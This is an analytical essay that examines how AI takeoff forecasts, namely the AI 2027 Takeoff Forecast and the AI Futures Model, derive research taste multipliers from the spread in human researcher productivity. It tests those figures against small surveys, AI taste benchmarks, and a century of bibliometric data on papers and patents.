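# Using the Spread in Human Research Productivity to Set AI Research Taste Multipliers

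## What a research taste multiplier is and what it would take to measure one

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at drawing the right lessons from the results, as distinct from skill at running the experiments. A research taste multiplier is how many times more progress a researcher or AI system gets from the same experiments than a median researcher at the same lab. It matters most to people who build takeoff models, which forecast how fast AI improves once AI systems do much or all of the research that improves them. In two such models from 2025, an AI with better taste multiplies the pace of progress, and the modellers based the size of the multiplier mainly on estimates of how much better the best human researchers are than typical ones.

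### Ideas, experiments and computing power

An AI researcher works in a loop of forming a hunch about what would make a model better, running an experiment, reading the result and forming the next hunch. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and their accounts fitted this loop. Six of them stressed planning, but it seemed to go quickly. Coding and debugging took most of the time, even for senior people. The interviews are two years old, and the division of hours has probably shifted since. The research institute Epoch AI tried to list the work in finer detail in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which is named after the US government's catalogue of occupations and has over sixty tasks in six categories. The list divides tasks that need some "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, especially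 finely because people disagree about how well AI does them.

The choice of experiments matters because experiments use computing power ("compute"), and a lab never has enough. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, sketches a typical month. Most of the compute goes into one big training run, and the teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with tiny warm-up runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that work at tiny scale move up to small scale, the ones that still work move up again, and a few end up in the big run. While one team writes code, another team's experiments use the chips.

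So a lab can speed up in two ways. It can get more experimental work done with the labour and compute it has, which is its experiment throughput. Or it can pick better experiments and learn more from each. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model from the same forecasters, the two multiply:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

A lab that runs 100 experiments a year, one in twenty of which improves the model, gets five improvements. It could get ten by running 200 experiments at the same success rate, or by running 100 with a success rate of one in ten.

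Even if taste and throughput are interchangeable in this way, it is useful to separate them because compute limits how much extra throughput can speed up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coding AI would make the coding part of research about a hundred times faster, but argue that research as a whole would speed up by far less, since experiments would still take time to run on the available chips. The AI company researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) also expected that compute for experiments would probably hold back a lab given hundreds of times more thinking. Better taste avoids this limit at least partly, because choosing better experiments gets more out of the same chips.

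Some people object here with Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. If coding is half of the work and AI doesn't speed it up, then automating the other half can at most double the pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better selection raises what the whole loop yields, so an AI that picked experiments three times as valuable would triple progress even if every step took as long as before. I think they're right, but an AI can only triple progress this way if experiments three times as valuable are available to pick.

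Not every modeller treats taste separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) as a plainer alternative to the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33 and no separate term for taste. Its author, Thomas Kwa, treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding, and ignores the later kind. He therefore offers the model as a forecast of when AI will take over AI research, not of how fast progress will be afterwards, because superhuman taste could make that progress much faster than his equations allow.

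Even if taste gets its own term, it isn't obvious that it is one skill. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, treats throughput, how much general insight a researcher draws from a given observation, and how well she explores as separate factors in research. Someone could be good at drawing insight from observations and poor at exploring, but the takeoff models combine the two into a single number.

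*Pseudocode for the model*, a working draft for an early takeoff model, describes a pool of 10,000 possible experiments of varying value. A team with taste 1 runs one at random, while a team with taste 3 draws three at random and runs the one that yields the most progress for the time it takes. For example, suppose the pool holds only ten experiments that take equally long, nine worth 1 unit of progress and one worth 10. A team with taste 1 averages 1.9 units per experiment, while a team with taste 3 finds the best one 30% of the time and averages 3.7. Taste 3 therefore gives a taste multiplier of about 1.9 in this example. The multiplier depends on how unequal the experiments are, and it would be 1 if they were all worth the same.

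The taste multiplier is different from the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. If a lab needs five weeks without AI to get as far as it gets in one week with it, the progress multiplier is 5. Better taste and faster coding both raise the progress multiplier.

### Why the number comes from people

The direct way to measure a taste multiplier would be to give two researchers the same problem, chips and programmers and see who gets further. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) did something close to this with 20 AI models and 24 human experts. The AI model acts as the researcher, designing experiments one after another on a fixed research problem. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, implements them and reports back, so that coding skill doesn't affect the score. Each attempt at one of the eight tasks ends after 40 hours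 of computing on an H100 (an Nvidia chip for AI) or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Sherburn defines taste here as compute efficiency, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the compute has twice the expert's taste.

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, came out at 2.3 times the expert baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This weakens the usual reason for using human data, which is that no AI with better-than-human taste exists to measure. That was reasonable when the modellers chose their numbers in 2025, but it is now true of only part of research taste.

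Sherburn gave the models their problems, so that test doesn't measure how well they choose problems. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from political economy, not AI research. The units also don't match. A researcher who needs half the compute for the same result doesn't necessarily get twice the result from the same compute, because researchers tend to learn less from later experiments on a problem than from early ones. Sherburn's baseline is the best of at least two expert attempts at each task, which doesn't correspond to either the median or the top researcher at any particular lab.

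Other tests of taste couldn't produce a multiplier even in principle. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning et al., 2026) scores a model's research proposals by how closely they match what the field published the following year. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scores a model by how often it prefers the same research proposals as experienced AI safety researchers. Both are sensible ways to find out whether a model has caught up with people. But a proposal better than anything the field thought of would score badly on *IdeaTaste*, and a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points on *TASTE* when it disagreed with them.

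Human researchers are the only group in which modellers can see taste vary and link that variation to an amount of progress. To estimate what an AI as good as the best human researcher would add, modellers look at how much more the best human adds than the median one. For an AI better than that, they extrapolate from the human spread.

### A lab of ten

Describing spread takes a few statistical terms, which a made-up lab is enough to illustrate. Ten researchers each get the same share of the chips for a year, and someone manages to score how much progress each made. The scores, from lowest to highest, are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.0.

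The median is the score with half the researchers above it and half below, which here is 1.0, midway between 0.9 and 1.1. The average is higher, at 1.2, because the top scores pull it up. A researcher's percentile is the share of the group that scored below her, so the one who scored 2.0, with eight of the ten below her, is at the 80th percentile. The median-to-top ratio is the best researcher's score (or the score at some stated high percentile) divided by the median, and in this lab it is 3.

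The standard deviation measures how far members of a group typically lie from the average. It works well for things like height that follow the bell curve, where about 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above average, but it works badly on these scores. Their standard deviation is about 0.8, so somebody two standard deviations below average would have made negative progress, while the best researcher is more than two above. Taking logarithms fixes this because it turns multiplication into addition. A lognormal distribution is one whose logarithm follows the bell curve, so each standard deviation on the log scale multiplies the score by a fixed factor. In this lab the factor is about 2. A researcher one standard deviation above the median on that scale scores 2.0, one standard deviation below scores 0.5, and the best researcher is about 1.6 above.

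Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the value of researchers at their imagined lab follows a lognormal distribution. They concede that it may not fit at the bottom, because labs hire above some cutoff. Under this assumption, multiplying a researcher's value by a fixed factor always moves her up by the same number of standard deviations, so they can place an AI some distance above the best human and calculate its multiplier.

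The median-to-top ratio also depends on how many people are in the group. If the made-up lab had a thousand researchers with the same spread, the person at the 99.9th percentile would be 3.1 standard deviations above the median, with a score of about 8.5. The ratio would rise from 3 to about 8.5 without any change in anyone's taste.

A power law has a heavier upper tail than a lognormal. Under a power law, each doubling of the level cuts the share of people above it by the same factor, whereas under a lognormal each doubling cuts the share by a larger factor than the one before. The figures below give the number of people one would expect above each level in a lab of a thousand. The lognormal has a factor of 2 per standard deviation, and the power law starts from the same share at twice the median and loses three quarters of the remaining people at each doubling.

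| Score, relative to the median | Lognormal: people above | Power law: people above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 159 | 159 |
| 4 | 23 | 40 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 2.5 |

With only ten researchers to look at, nobody could tell which of the two shapes they came from.

### Four things "X times better" can mean

People who say the best researchers are a certain number of times better than the rest may mean different things by it. These meanings give different ratios even within one small lab, for example when comparing the researcher who scored 3.0 with a colleague at the median.

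The plainest meaning of research productivity is output per year. Suppose a researcher makes three times as much progress as her colleague with the same number of chips. Labs don't hand out chips equally, and hers gives her twice the usual share, so she makes six times as much progress in a year as her colleague. Counts of papers or patents measure something like this, so they mix a researcher's judgement with her resources.

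Output per project strips the extra resources out. Experiment for experiment, she gets three times what he gets.

A researcher's counterfactual contribution is the progress that wouldn't have happened, or would have come later, without them. Suppose one researcher makes six units of progress in a year and another makes one. Without them, their colleagues would have found four of the first researcher's six units and half of the second's one unit. The first has then added two units and the second half a unit, so by this measure the first is four times as good. If the colleagues would have found five of the six, the first would be only twice as good.

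If all ten researchers in the lab were as good as she is, with the chips again shared equally, the lab's yearly total would rise from 12 units to 30, making it 2.5 times faster. It would be three times faster than a lab of ten median researchers, who would make 10 units. Both figures assume that ten people with her judgement wouldn't all want to run the same experiment.

Takeoff models need the whole-lab figure because a lab can run copies of an AI that matches its best researcher in every research role. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked people who had worked at AI companies how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher, compared with everyone being as good as its median one. The AI Futures Model uses the ratio of top to median researchers' "value per selected experiment", which sounds more like output per project. But the AI Futures Project defines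 its superhuman researcher as an AI whose taste equals that of a lab where every human is as good as the best one, so the per-experiment ratio stands in for the whole-lab one. The two are equal only if each person's experiments add to the total without overlapping anyone else's and throughput doesn't change.

Checking a multiplier that comes from human data starts with the ratio the modellers assume, between three and four for taste alone, and how they arrived at it. The next step is to measure the inequality of research output in papers and patents, which anyone can count. Some of that inequality comes from volume, luck or reputation, and those effects have to be removed before the rest looks like skill. The deaths of star scientists provide a natural experiment for estimating how much of a top researcher's work others would have done anyway. Little of this evidence comes from inside AI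 labs, so it needs comparing with the labs' own anecdotes, pay and tests of judgement. The differences between people then have to be converted into a speed for a whole lab. For AI systems better than any human researcher, the last step is to extend the human spread beyond the data, where the choice between a lognormal and a power law makes a large difference.

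## The multipliers the takeoff models assume and where they came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland built their April 2025 forecast around four increasingly capable kinds of AI and estimated a progress multiplier for each.

| Milestone | Definition | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | As good as the company's best coder at the coding in AI research | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | As good as the best human researcher at all of AI research | 25 |
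| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Ahead of the best human researcher by twice that researcher's lead over the median, measured in logarithms | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

The coder and both kinds of AI researcher also work 30 times faster than people, and the company can run 30 times as many of them as it has human researchers.

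The 5 comes from guesses about what a company could do with almost unlimited coding, such as putting all its chips behind its most promising project for a while, or catching bugs before they waste an experiment. Only the other three numbers use the spread between human researchers, and the estimate of that spread came mainly from a survey of eight people.

### Eight friends

Between November 2024 and March 2025 the two forecasters asked some of their friends, who worked or had worked as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go with a staff of all the best people than with an all-median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 times before they saw any answers. The median answer was 6.25. For taste alone, which they call experiment selection, the median was 3.25. (They also write the larger figure as 6.5 in one place and as about 6 in another,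 but 6.25 is the one they calculate with.)

If taste and other skills multiply, the other skills account for a factor of 6.25 / 3.25, or about 1.9. So the respondents seem to think the best people at their companies stand out more for their judgement than for their engineering. This split is rough, since the medians of separate answers don't have to multiply exactly.

Eight answers is very few. If the respondents had been randomly chosen employees, one could be 93% confident that the median opinion at those companies lay between the second-lowest and second-highest answers, which is often a wide gap. But they were friends of people who forecast AI takeoff, and such friends probably find a fast takeoff more plausible than their colleagues do. Someone who expects better judgement to speed up AI a great deal is likely to give a high number here. Choosing friends could therefore have raised the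 median by a little or a lot, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

It's also unclear whom the respondents had in mind as the best, because Kokotajlo and Lifland published only a paraphrase of their question, which doesn't specify this. One engineer might think of the best of thirty colleagues they know well, while another thinks of the best researcher in the whole company. The best of thirty people is at about the 97th percentile, 1.9 standard deviations above the median. If that person has 3.25 times the median taste, and taste follows a lognormal distribution, then someone at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations up, has about 7 times the median taste. If the respondent meant the best of a thousand, the multiplier at the 99.9th percentile is 3.25.

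It's also unclear whether anyone at a lab could know the answer, because no company has ever consisted only of its best people. Employees do see that some colleagues' projects succeed more often, but those colleagues may also have more chips and stronger collaborators. A respondent would have to discount those advantages and then imagine hundreds of such colleagues sharing the same chips without getting in each other's way.

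Kokotajlo and Lifland also believed in a large spread because of their conversations with researchers at AI companies and the differences in pay there. This evidence suggests that the ratio is well above 1, but not that it is 6.25 in particular.

### From 6.25 to 25

A company that replaces its staff with SARs already has some of the best researchers, so it gains less than it would if its whole staff were median. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that going from the actual staff to a staff of the best brings half the speedup of starting from an all-median staff. They halve on a log scale, which means taking the square root of 6.25, so the speedup is 2.5, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 5. This number goes into the SAR's multiplier, though whether a square root is the right correction depends on how talent is spread within a real company.

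One of their estimates of that multiplier assumes that every researcher becomes a digital copy who works 30 times faster. The chips are no faster, so each copy has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of its own working time. To judge how much this would hurt, they informally polled six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 0.6 times their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 for researchers at the leading labs, who depend more on compute, and extrapolated to 0.22 for a thirtieth of the compute. Multiplying 30 by 0.22 gives about 7. Their formula, 0.4 raised to the power of log₁₀ 30, gives 0.26 rather than 0.22, but this hardly changes the result.

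Having 30 times as many researchers then adds a factor of 3, which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated by brainstorming what the extra researchers could do, such as watching experiments as they run and stopping the unpromising ones. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher adds the factor of 2.5. Finally, they apply a penalty because a staff of copies would share the same blind spots. They "wildly guess" that this multiplies the pace of research by between about 0.25 and 0.95. Combining all the ranges gives an overall multiplier of 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139.

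Speed and numbers contribute a factor of 7 × 3 = 21 to this estimate. The human spread contributes a factor of 2.5, but it makes sense to combine it with the penalty, since a company that fills its staff with copies of its best researcher gets both the gain and the penalty. The middle of the penalty's range is about 0.5, so together they multiply progress by only about 1.2. If the survey had found no difference between the best and median researchers, the estimate would have been about 10.

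The other estimate they relied on starts from interviews in March 2024 with five people who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked how fast AI would progress if the company had 30 AI copies of each employee, working 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this, because about half of AI progress comes from more training compute and their multiplier counts only software. Then they multiplied by the same 2.5 for talent and got 24.

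They were surprised by how well 26 and 24 agreed, and they settled on 25. The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Both estimates include the 2.5, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. The interview estimate also leaves out the penalty for lost diversity, even though its AIs would also be copies of the best researchers. With a penalty of 0.5, it would have been about 12.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried multiplying a longer list of effects, including a factor of 1.5 to 5 for the higher quality of the AIs' taste and 2 to 8 for the better taste that comes from having so many researchers think about each choice. The result was 417, and they gave it little weight because it felt too high. The five interviewees, who know AI research well, also gave estimates of individual effects, such as debugging experiments before running them. These multiplied to about 14, while their estimate of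 the overall effect was about 5. The 6.25 came from the same kind of people answering the same kind of question, and there's no obvious reason why it would depend less on how the question was asked.

### From 25 to 2,000

By definition, a SIAR is two median-to-top jumps above the best human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland take each jump to be worth 3.25, the survey's figure for taste alone, because once AIs do all the coding, further improvements in coding would add little with the same chips. Two jumps multiply to about 10.6, which they round to 10 and apply to the SAR's 25 to get 250. If they had used 6.25 per jump, the SIAR's multiplier would have been almost 1,000.

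A SIAR is no faster or more numerous than a SAR, so the whole tenfold step comes from the human spread, on the assumption that it continues past the best human. Squaring the spread also squares any error in the survey. If the best researchers have twice the median taste, the step is a factor of 4 and the SIAR's multiplier is 100, but if they have five times the median taste, the step is a factor of 25 and the multiplier is 625.

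Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that reaching superintelligence takes another 1.25 steps of the same size. The AI needs somewhat less than one step to be as far above the best researcher in the whole field as a SIAR is above the best at one company, and about half a step to become as good at everything else. At a factor of 10 per step, 1.25 steps would give a multiplier of about 18. They lower it to 8 because they expect diminishing returns, for a total of 250 × 8 = 2,000.

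The table below splits the multipliers by where they come from, using the step-by-step estimate for the SAR.

| Step | Speed and number of copies | Human spread | Loss of diversity | Multiplier reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone to SAR | 21 | 2.5 | about 0.5 | about 25 |
| SAR to SIAR | none | 10 | none | 250 |
| SIAR to superintelligence | none | 8 | none | 2,000 |

The human spread contributes a total factor of 200, and everything else contributes about 10. Someone who doubts the survey therefore has good reason to reject the 2,000x multiplier but little reason to reject the 25x one.

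To set the dates in the forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, and then work out how much AI help shortens this. For the step from a SAR to a SIAR, they suppose that it takes about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, to build an AI as good as the median researcher, and 5 more to build a SAR. The total stock of research therefore grows by half, from 10 to 15. A SIAR is two further jumps of the same size, so the stock has to grow by half twice more, from 15 to about 34, which would take human researchers about 19 more years.

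With AI help, the 19 years of work take about 0.3 years if the multiplier rises exponentially from 25 to 250 as the work gets done. This is also the median from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. If the median-to-top ratio were 2 instead of 3.25, the multiplier would rise only to 100, and the work would take about 0.4 years. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the work would take about 0.75 years.

The survey therefore affects the dates less than one might expect, and the estimate of the human-only years affects them more. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for those years is 2.3 to 380. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said the method's biggest weakness is that it's hard to know how to ask anyone about human-only years.

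The survey ratio doesn't appear in the calculation of the 19 years, so a larger gap between the median and the best researcher makes a SIAR more powerful without making it harder to build, though one would expect a larger gap to take longer to cross. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that if 5 years on top of 10 are enough for a roughly fivefold jump, each doubling of total research produces about four doublings of the progress multiplier. Tom Davidson, who built an earlier takeoff model, put this number at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. The same jump would take 12 years with 2 and about 28 with 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Davidson mostly measures the fall in resources needed to reach an old level of ability, which misses the value of reaching new ones. They may be right, but we still can't determine takeoff speed from the human spread without a separate estimate of how hard the spread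 is to cross.

### One researcher in a thousand

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, replaces the four fixed multipliers with a simulation. It treats human research taste as lognormally distributed and sets the median researcher's taste to 1 and the 99.9th-percentile researcher's to 3.7.

Those two numbers determine the whole distribution. The 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, and the natural logarithm of 3.7 is 1.31, so each standard deviation adds 1.31 / 3.09 = 0.42 to the logarithm of taste. This multiplies taste by e^0.42, or about 1.5.

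| Percentile among researchers | Standard deviations above the median | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0 | 1 |
| 84th | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90th | 1.28 | 1.7 |
| 99th | 2.33 | 2.7 |
| 99.9th | 3.09 | 3.7 |

This spread is fairly modest. In the earlier hypothetical lab of ten researchers, each standard deviation multiplied progress by 2, and the 99.9th percentile was 8.5. The spread is also close to the old forecast. If the best researcher in the 2025 survey was one in a thousand, the 3.25 implies a factor of just under 1.5 per standard deviation.

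The simulation multiplies an AI's progress per experiment by this factor, about 1.5, for each standard deviation its taste is above the median human researcher's. An AI two standard deviations above gets 2.3 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. If the factor were 2, it would get 4 times as much. For the lab as a whole, the model averages the taste of all the humans and AIs still doing research, instead of taking a square root.

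The AI Futures Project lists the ratio of top to median researchers as one of three inputs that determine whether better taste alone can make progress accelerate. The new model predicts a slower takeoff than the old forecast did. The forecasters attribute most of the difference to how quickly AIs' taste improves as effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows, not to the ratio. They estimated that rate from how fast AIs had passed through the human range at other skills.

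The ratio still matters in the new model. In the forecasters' sensitivity analysis, it is one of the inputs that could individually stretch the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence beyond six and a half years. Other inputs are less certain, though. METR points to a parameter for whether AIs find each doubling of task length easier than the last, which alone could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

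The forecasters checked the lognormal shape against a survey with 12 respondents. They used the answers to calculate how much taste rises per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher, and how much it rises per standard deviation between the median and the top. If taste is lognormal, the ratio of the two rates is 1. The median ratio in the survey was 1.01 assuming respondents had in mind a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 assuming a population of 100.

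Suppose a respondent thinks the top researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the median taste and the 90th-percentile researcher has 1.7 times. Those answers match the table above, and the ratio is about 1. If she says 1.4 instead of 1.7, she thinks the very best stand out more from the merely good than they would under a lognormal, but the ratio, measured on the log scale, rises only to about 1.3. The change is small partly because the stretch from the 90th percentile to the top makes up more than half of the stretch from the median to the top. With 12 people giving round numbers, a median ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence for the lognormal.

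This check is no evidence for the 3.7 figure. It tests only the shape of the distribution within the human range, and every lognormal passes it, however wide. A respondent who thinks the top researcher has 10 times the median taste and the 90th-percentile researcher has 2.6 times would also produce a ratio of 1. The forecasters warned readers not to put much weight on the check.

### Intuition and later updates

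In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer to the older forecast, saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement and is highly uncertain. They argue that any forecast has to include some intuition because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate takeoff speeds conclusively. The AI Futures Project likewise says that only some of the new model's parameter values are grounded in data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Readers can change any of them on the model's website.

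The disclaimers are fair, but they apply to some numbers more than others. Nobody can yet study whether a staff of copies would lose half its speed through shared blind spots. The gap between the best researchers and typical ones, however, concerns people who already exist, and economists have studied it in other fields for decades. Both forecasts nonetheless base their estimates of that gap on surveys of people at or near AI companies, with 20 respondents in total, or fewer if anyone answered both.

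Neither figure for human taste has changed since. The forecasters' January 2026 corrections to the December post moved the dates for automated coding back slightly and made the takeoff a bit slower. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave new median dates, about 2032 for automated coding and 2034 or 2035 for an AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, but no new figure for the human spread. He said they get the range of human taste "from mostly surveying other people".

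He was more concerned about how fast AIs' taste improves as they become more capable, which he said nobody had studied publicly. Sherburn's *TasteVal* has since begun to measure AI taste. The model expresses the rate of improvement in human standard deviations, so its results also depend on how much one standard deviation speeds up research. An AI that gains one standard deviation of taste speeds up research by 1.5 times if the 3.7 figure for one researcher in a thousand is right, and by 2 times if the true figure is 8.5.

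## Measuring how unequal research output is: papers and patents

The surveys behind the takeoff models asked people to guess how far the best researchers stand above the median. People have also counted researchers' actual papers and patents for a century. The gaps in those counts are far larger than 3.7, but much of the difference comes from what people counted and whom they included.

### Lotka's law

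Counts of research output began with Lotka (1926), *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*. Alfred Lotka wanted to know how much people of different ability contribute to science, and started with the volume of their work. He counted the entries for the 6,891 chemists whose names began with A or B in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which listed practically all the chemistry of those ten years. He credited each joint paper only to its senior author. He then did the same for the 1,325 physicists in Felix Auerbach's historical table of physics, which ran up to 1900 and included only outstanding contributions.

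Of the chemists, 3,991 had one entry, 1,059 had two and 493 had three. When Lotka plotted the number of authors against the number of papers, with both axes on a log scale, the points lay close to a straight line, which is how a power law looks on such a plot. The number of authors fell as the number of papers raised to the power 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists. Rounding both to 2 gives the formula that people now call Lotka's law:

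authors with n papers = authors with one paper / n²

So for every 100 authors with one paper, there are 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. The total number of authors is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64, times the number with one paper, which makes one-paper authors about 61% of the total. The actual figures were 58% for the chemists and 59% for the physicists.

Under Lotka's law, more than half of authors have only one paper, so the median author has one. The terms from 1/n² onwards add up to roughly 1/n, so the share of authors with at least n papers is about 0.61/n. This share is one in a thousand when n is about 600, so the author at the 99.9th percentile has about 600 times the output of the median author.

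No chemist in Lotka's data came near 600 papers in ten years, which is more than one a week. The chemist at the 99.9th percentile, the seventh most productive of the 6,891, had 80 papers, which is 80 times the median. The most prolific, Emil Abderhalden, had 346, and Lotka remarked that such figures aren't the product of one person working unassisted. Lotka fitted his line only to chemists with up to 30 papers, because too few had more, and the 600 comes from extending the line to twenty times that range. If the inverse-square formula had held further up, about 42 chemists would have had 100 papers or more, but only four did.

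Lotka claimed only to have found the pattern in the two cases he examined, but others treated it as a law of intellectual work in general. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, returned to the original method and concluded that later investigators were wrong to extend the law to the humanities and to map librarianship.

### Why 80 and 3.7 can both be right

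Even 80 is more than twenty times the AI Futures Model's 3.7, but the 3.7 is a ratio of progress per experiment, while the 80 is a ratio of papers per decade, which also depends on how many projects and assistants each person had. If the top chemist ran twenty times as many projects as the median chemist and was four times as likely to get a publishable result from each, he would publish 80 times as many papers with only a fourfold advantage per project. He would also publish 80 times as many if he ran 80 times as many projects and had no advantage per project.

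The median chemist also differs from the median researcher in the AI Futures Model, who does research full time. The median chemist published once in ten years, and some chemists with a single publication were presumably students who wrote up one piece of work and left, or industry chemists paid to do other work.

Paper counts also don't measure the papers' quality. Auerbach's table partly corrects for this because he left out unimportant work, and Lotka was surprised that the slope was nearly the same. But the physicists' totals, which cover whole careers, were lower, and the top two had 48 entries each.

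### A modern count, and Price's law

*The Skewness of Scientific Productivity* (Ruiz-Castillo and Costas, 2014) measured how unevenly 7.7 million journal articles from 2003 to 2011 were spread across authors. It used an algorithm to group the articles by author, then assigned the authors to 30 fields. Someone who published in three fields counted as three authors, for a total of 17.2 million. On average across the fields, 69% of authors had a single article in the nine years. About 6% of authors wrote 35% of the articles. The distribution had much the same shape in every field, though the average number of papers per author ranged from about 1.5 in several social sciences to 8.2 in astronomy.

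The 69% is probably too high. When it is unclear whether two papers belong to the same person, the algorithm tends to assign them to different people, which creates extra authors with one paper each. Counting a person separately in each field has a similar effect. *An investigation on the skewness patterns and fractal nature of research productivity* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Soldatenkova, 2018) avoids the second problem by studying researchers in one national system, where each person's work could be added up across all fields.

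Counts like these can also test a well-known claim by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he proposed that the number of authors who write half of a field's papers is the square root of the total number of authors. In a field of 100 authors, 10 people would write half of the papers, and in a field of 10,000, 100 people would. The share of authors who write half of the papers would therefore shrink as the field grows, in this example from 10% to 1%.

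Research output is very unequal, but much less so than Price thought. Under Price's law, the square root of the number of authors in a field write half of its papers. This fails badly on Lotka's 6,891 chemists. The square root of 6,891 is 83, and the 83 most productive chemists wrote about 18% of the 22,939 papers. It took about 600 chemists, or 9% of them, to write half. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas found that 14.5% of authors wrote half of the papers in an average field. Their fields had more than half a million authors on average, so Price's law would have predicted about one author in 750.

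The share of people who produce half of the output is also a convenient way to compare these counts with the takeoff models. If output is lognormal and its natural logarithm has standard deviation s, half of all output comes from people more than s standard deviations above the median. In the AI Futures Model, s is 0.42, so about 34% of people are above that point. In a lab of 1,000 researchers with equal access to chips, about 340 would therefore make half of the progress, compared with 32 under Price's law.

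Full-time academics fall in between. Kyvik's 1989 study, which Ruiz-Castillo and Costas describe, used questionnaire responses from 1,569 tenured academics in Norway, 78% of the total. On average across four broad fields, 18% of them wrote half of the publications. If their output is lognormal, s is about 0.92, each standard deviation multiplies output by 2.5, and someone at the 99.9th percentile publishes about 17 times as much as the median. If these academics are comparable to chemists from the 1910s, looking only at people with permanent research jobs lowers the ratio from 80 to 17.

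### Inside company and government laboratories

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley compared the publications and patents of staff within large American laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven. Their rates of output varied widely and were roughly lognormally distributed.

Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper takes several abilities whose effects multiply. He listed eight, including thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write up, writing well and responding to criticism. Someone who is hopeless at any one of these publishes almost nothing, however good she is at the others. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight publishes 1.5⁸, or about 25 times, as much. The logarithm of output is then the sum of the logarithms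 of the abilities, and a sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve, so output itself tends to follow a lognormal distribution.

Three of the eight abilities are matters of judgement and so belong to taste, namely choosing the problem, recognising the result and knowing when to stop. The other five are closer to execution and persistence. A researcher who is 50% better than her colleague at all eight publishes 25 times as much but has only 1.5³, or about 3.4 times, the taste. The similarity between 3.4 and 3.7 isn't meaningful, since Shockley chose 50% only as an illustration.

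But few people are much better at everything. If the eight abilities are independent and each multiplies output by 1.3 per standard deviation, the person at the 99.9th percentile of output publishes about 10 times as much as the median person. For the three abilities that make up taste, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 4. Both ratios are larger if the abilities are positively correlated.

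Patents also show how unequal researchers' output is within companies. *Patent Bibliometrics* (Narin, 1994) describes the semiconductor patents of Xerox, AT&T, Fuji Electric and Matsushita Electric, based on work that Narin and Anthony Breitzman published at length in 1995. At Xerox, 119 inventors received one patent in eight years, 16 received two, 10 received three, and so on up to one inventor with 18. The other three companies had similar distributions. Patents were also concentrated at 43 German companies in the chemical, electrical and mechanical industries, where a small group of key inventors was responsible for most of each company's technological performance.

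The Xerox inventors are a better comparison for an AI lab than Lotka's chemists, since they had the same employer and worked on the same technology. The most prolific still had 18 times as many patents as the median. If they had differed only as much as researchers in the AI Futures Model do, the top inventor out of 150 or so would have had about 3 times the median. But patent counts leave out employees who never got a patent, and they don't distinguish an inventor who had many good ideas from a manager whose name went on the team's patents.

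Narin also thought that the number of inventors with n patents might fall faster than 1/n². The exponent greatly affects the top of the distribution. The table gives the output of the person at the 99.9th percentile if the number of people with n papers or patents falls as n to the given power. The median is 1 in every row.

| Exponent | Output at the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|
| 1.89 (Lotka's chemists) | about 1,400 |
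| 2 (Lotka's law) | about 600 |
| 2.5 | about 63 |
| 3 | about 21 |

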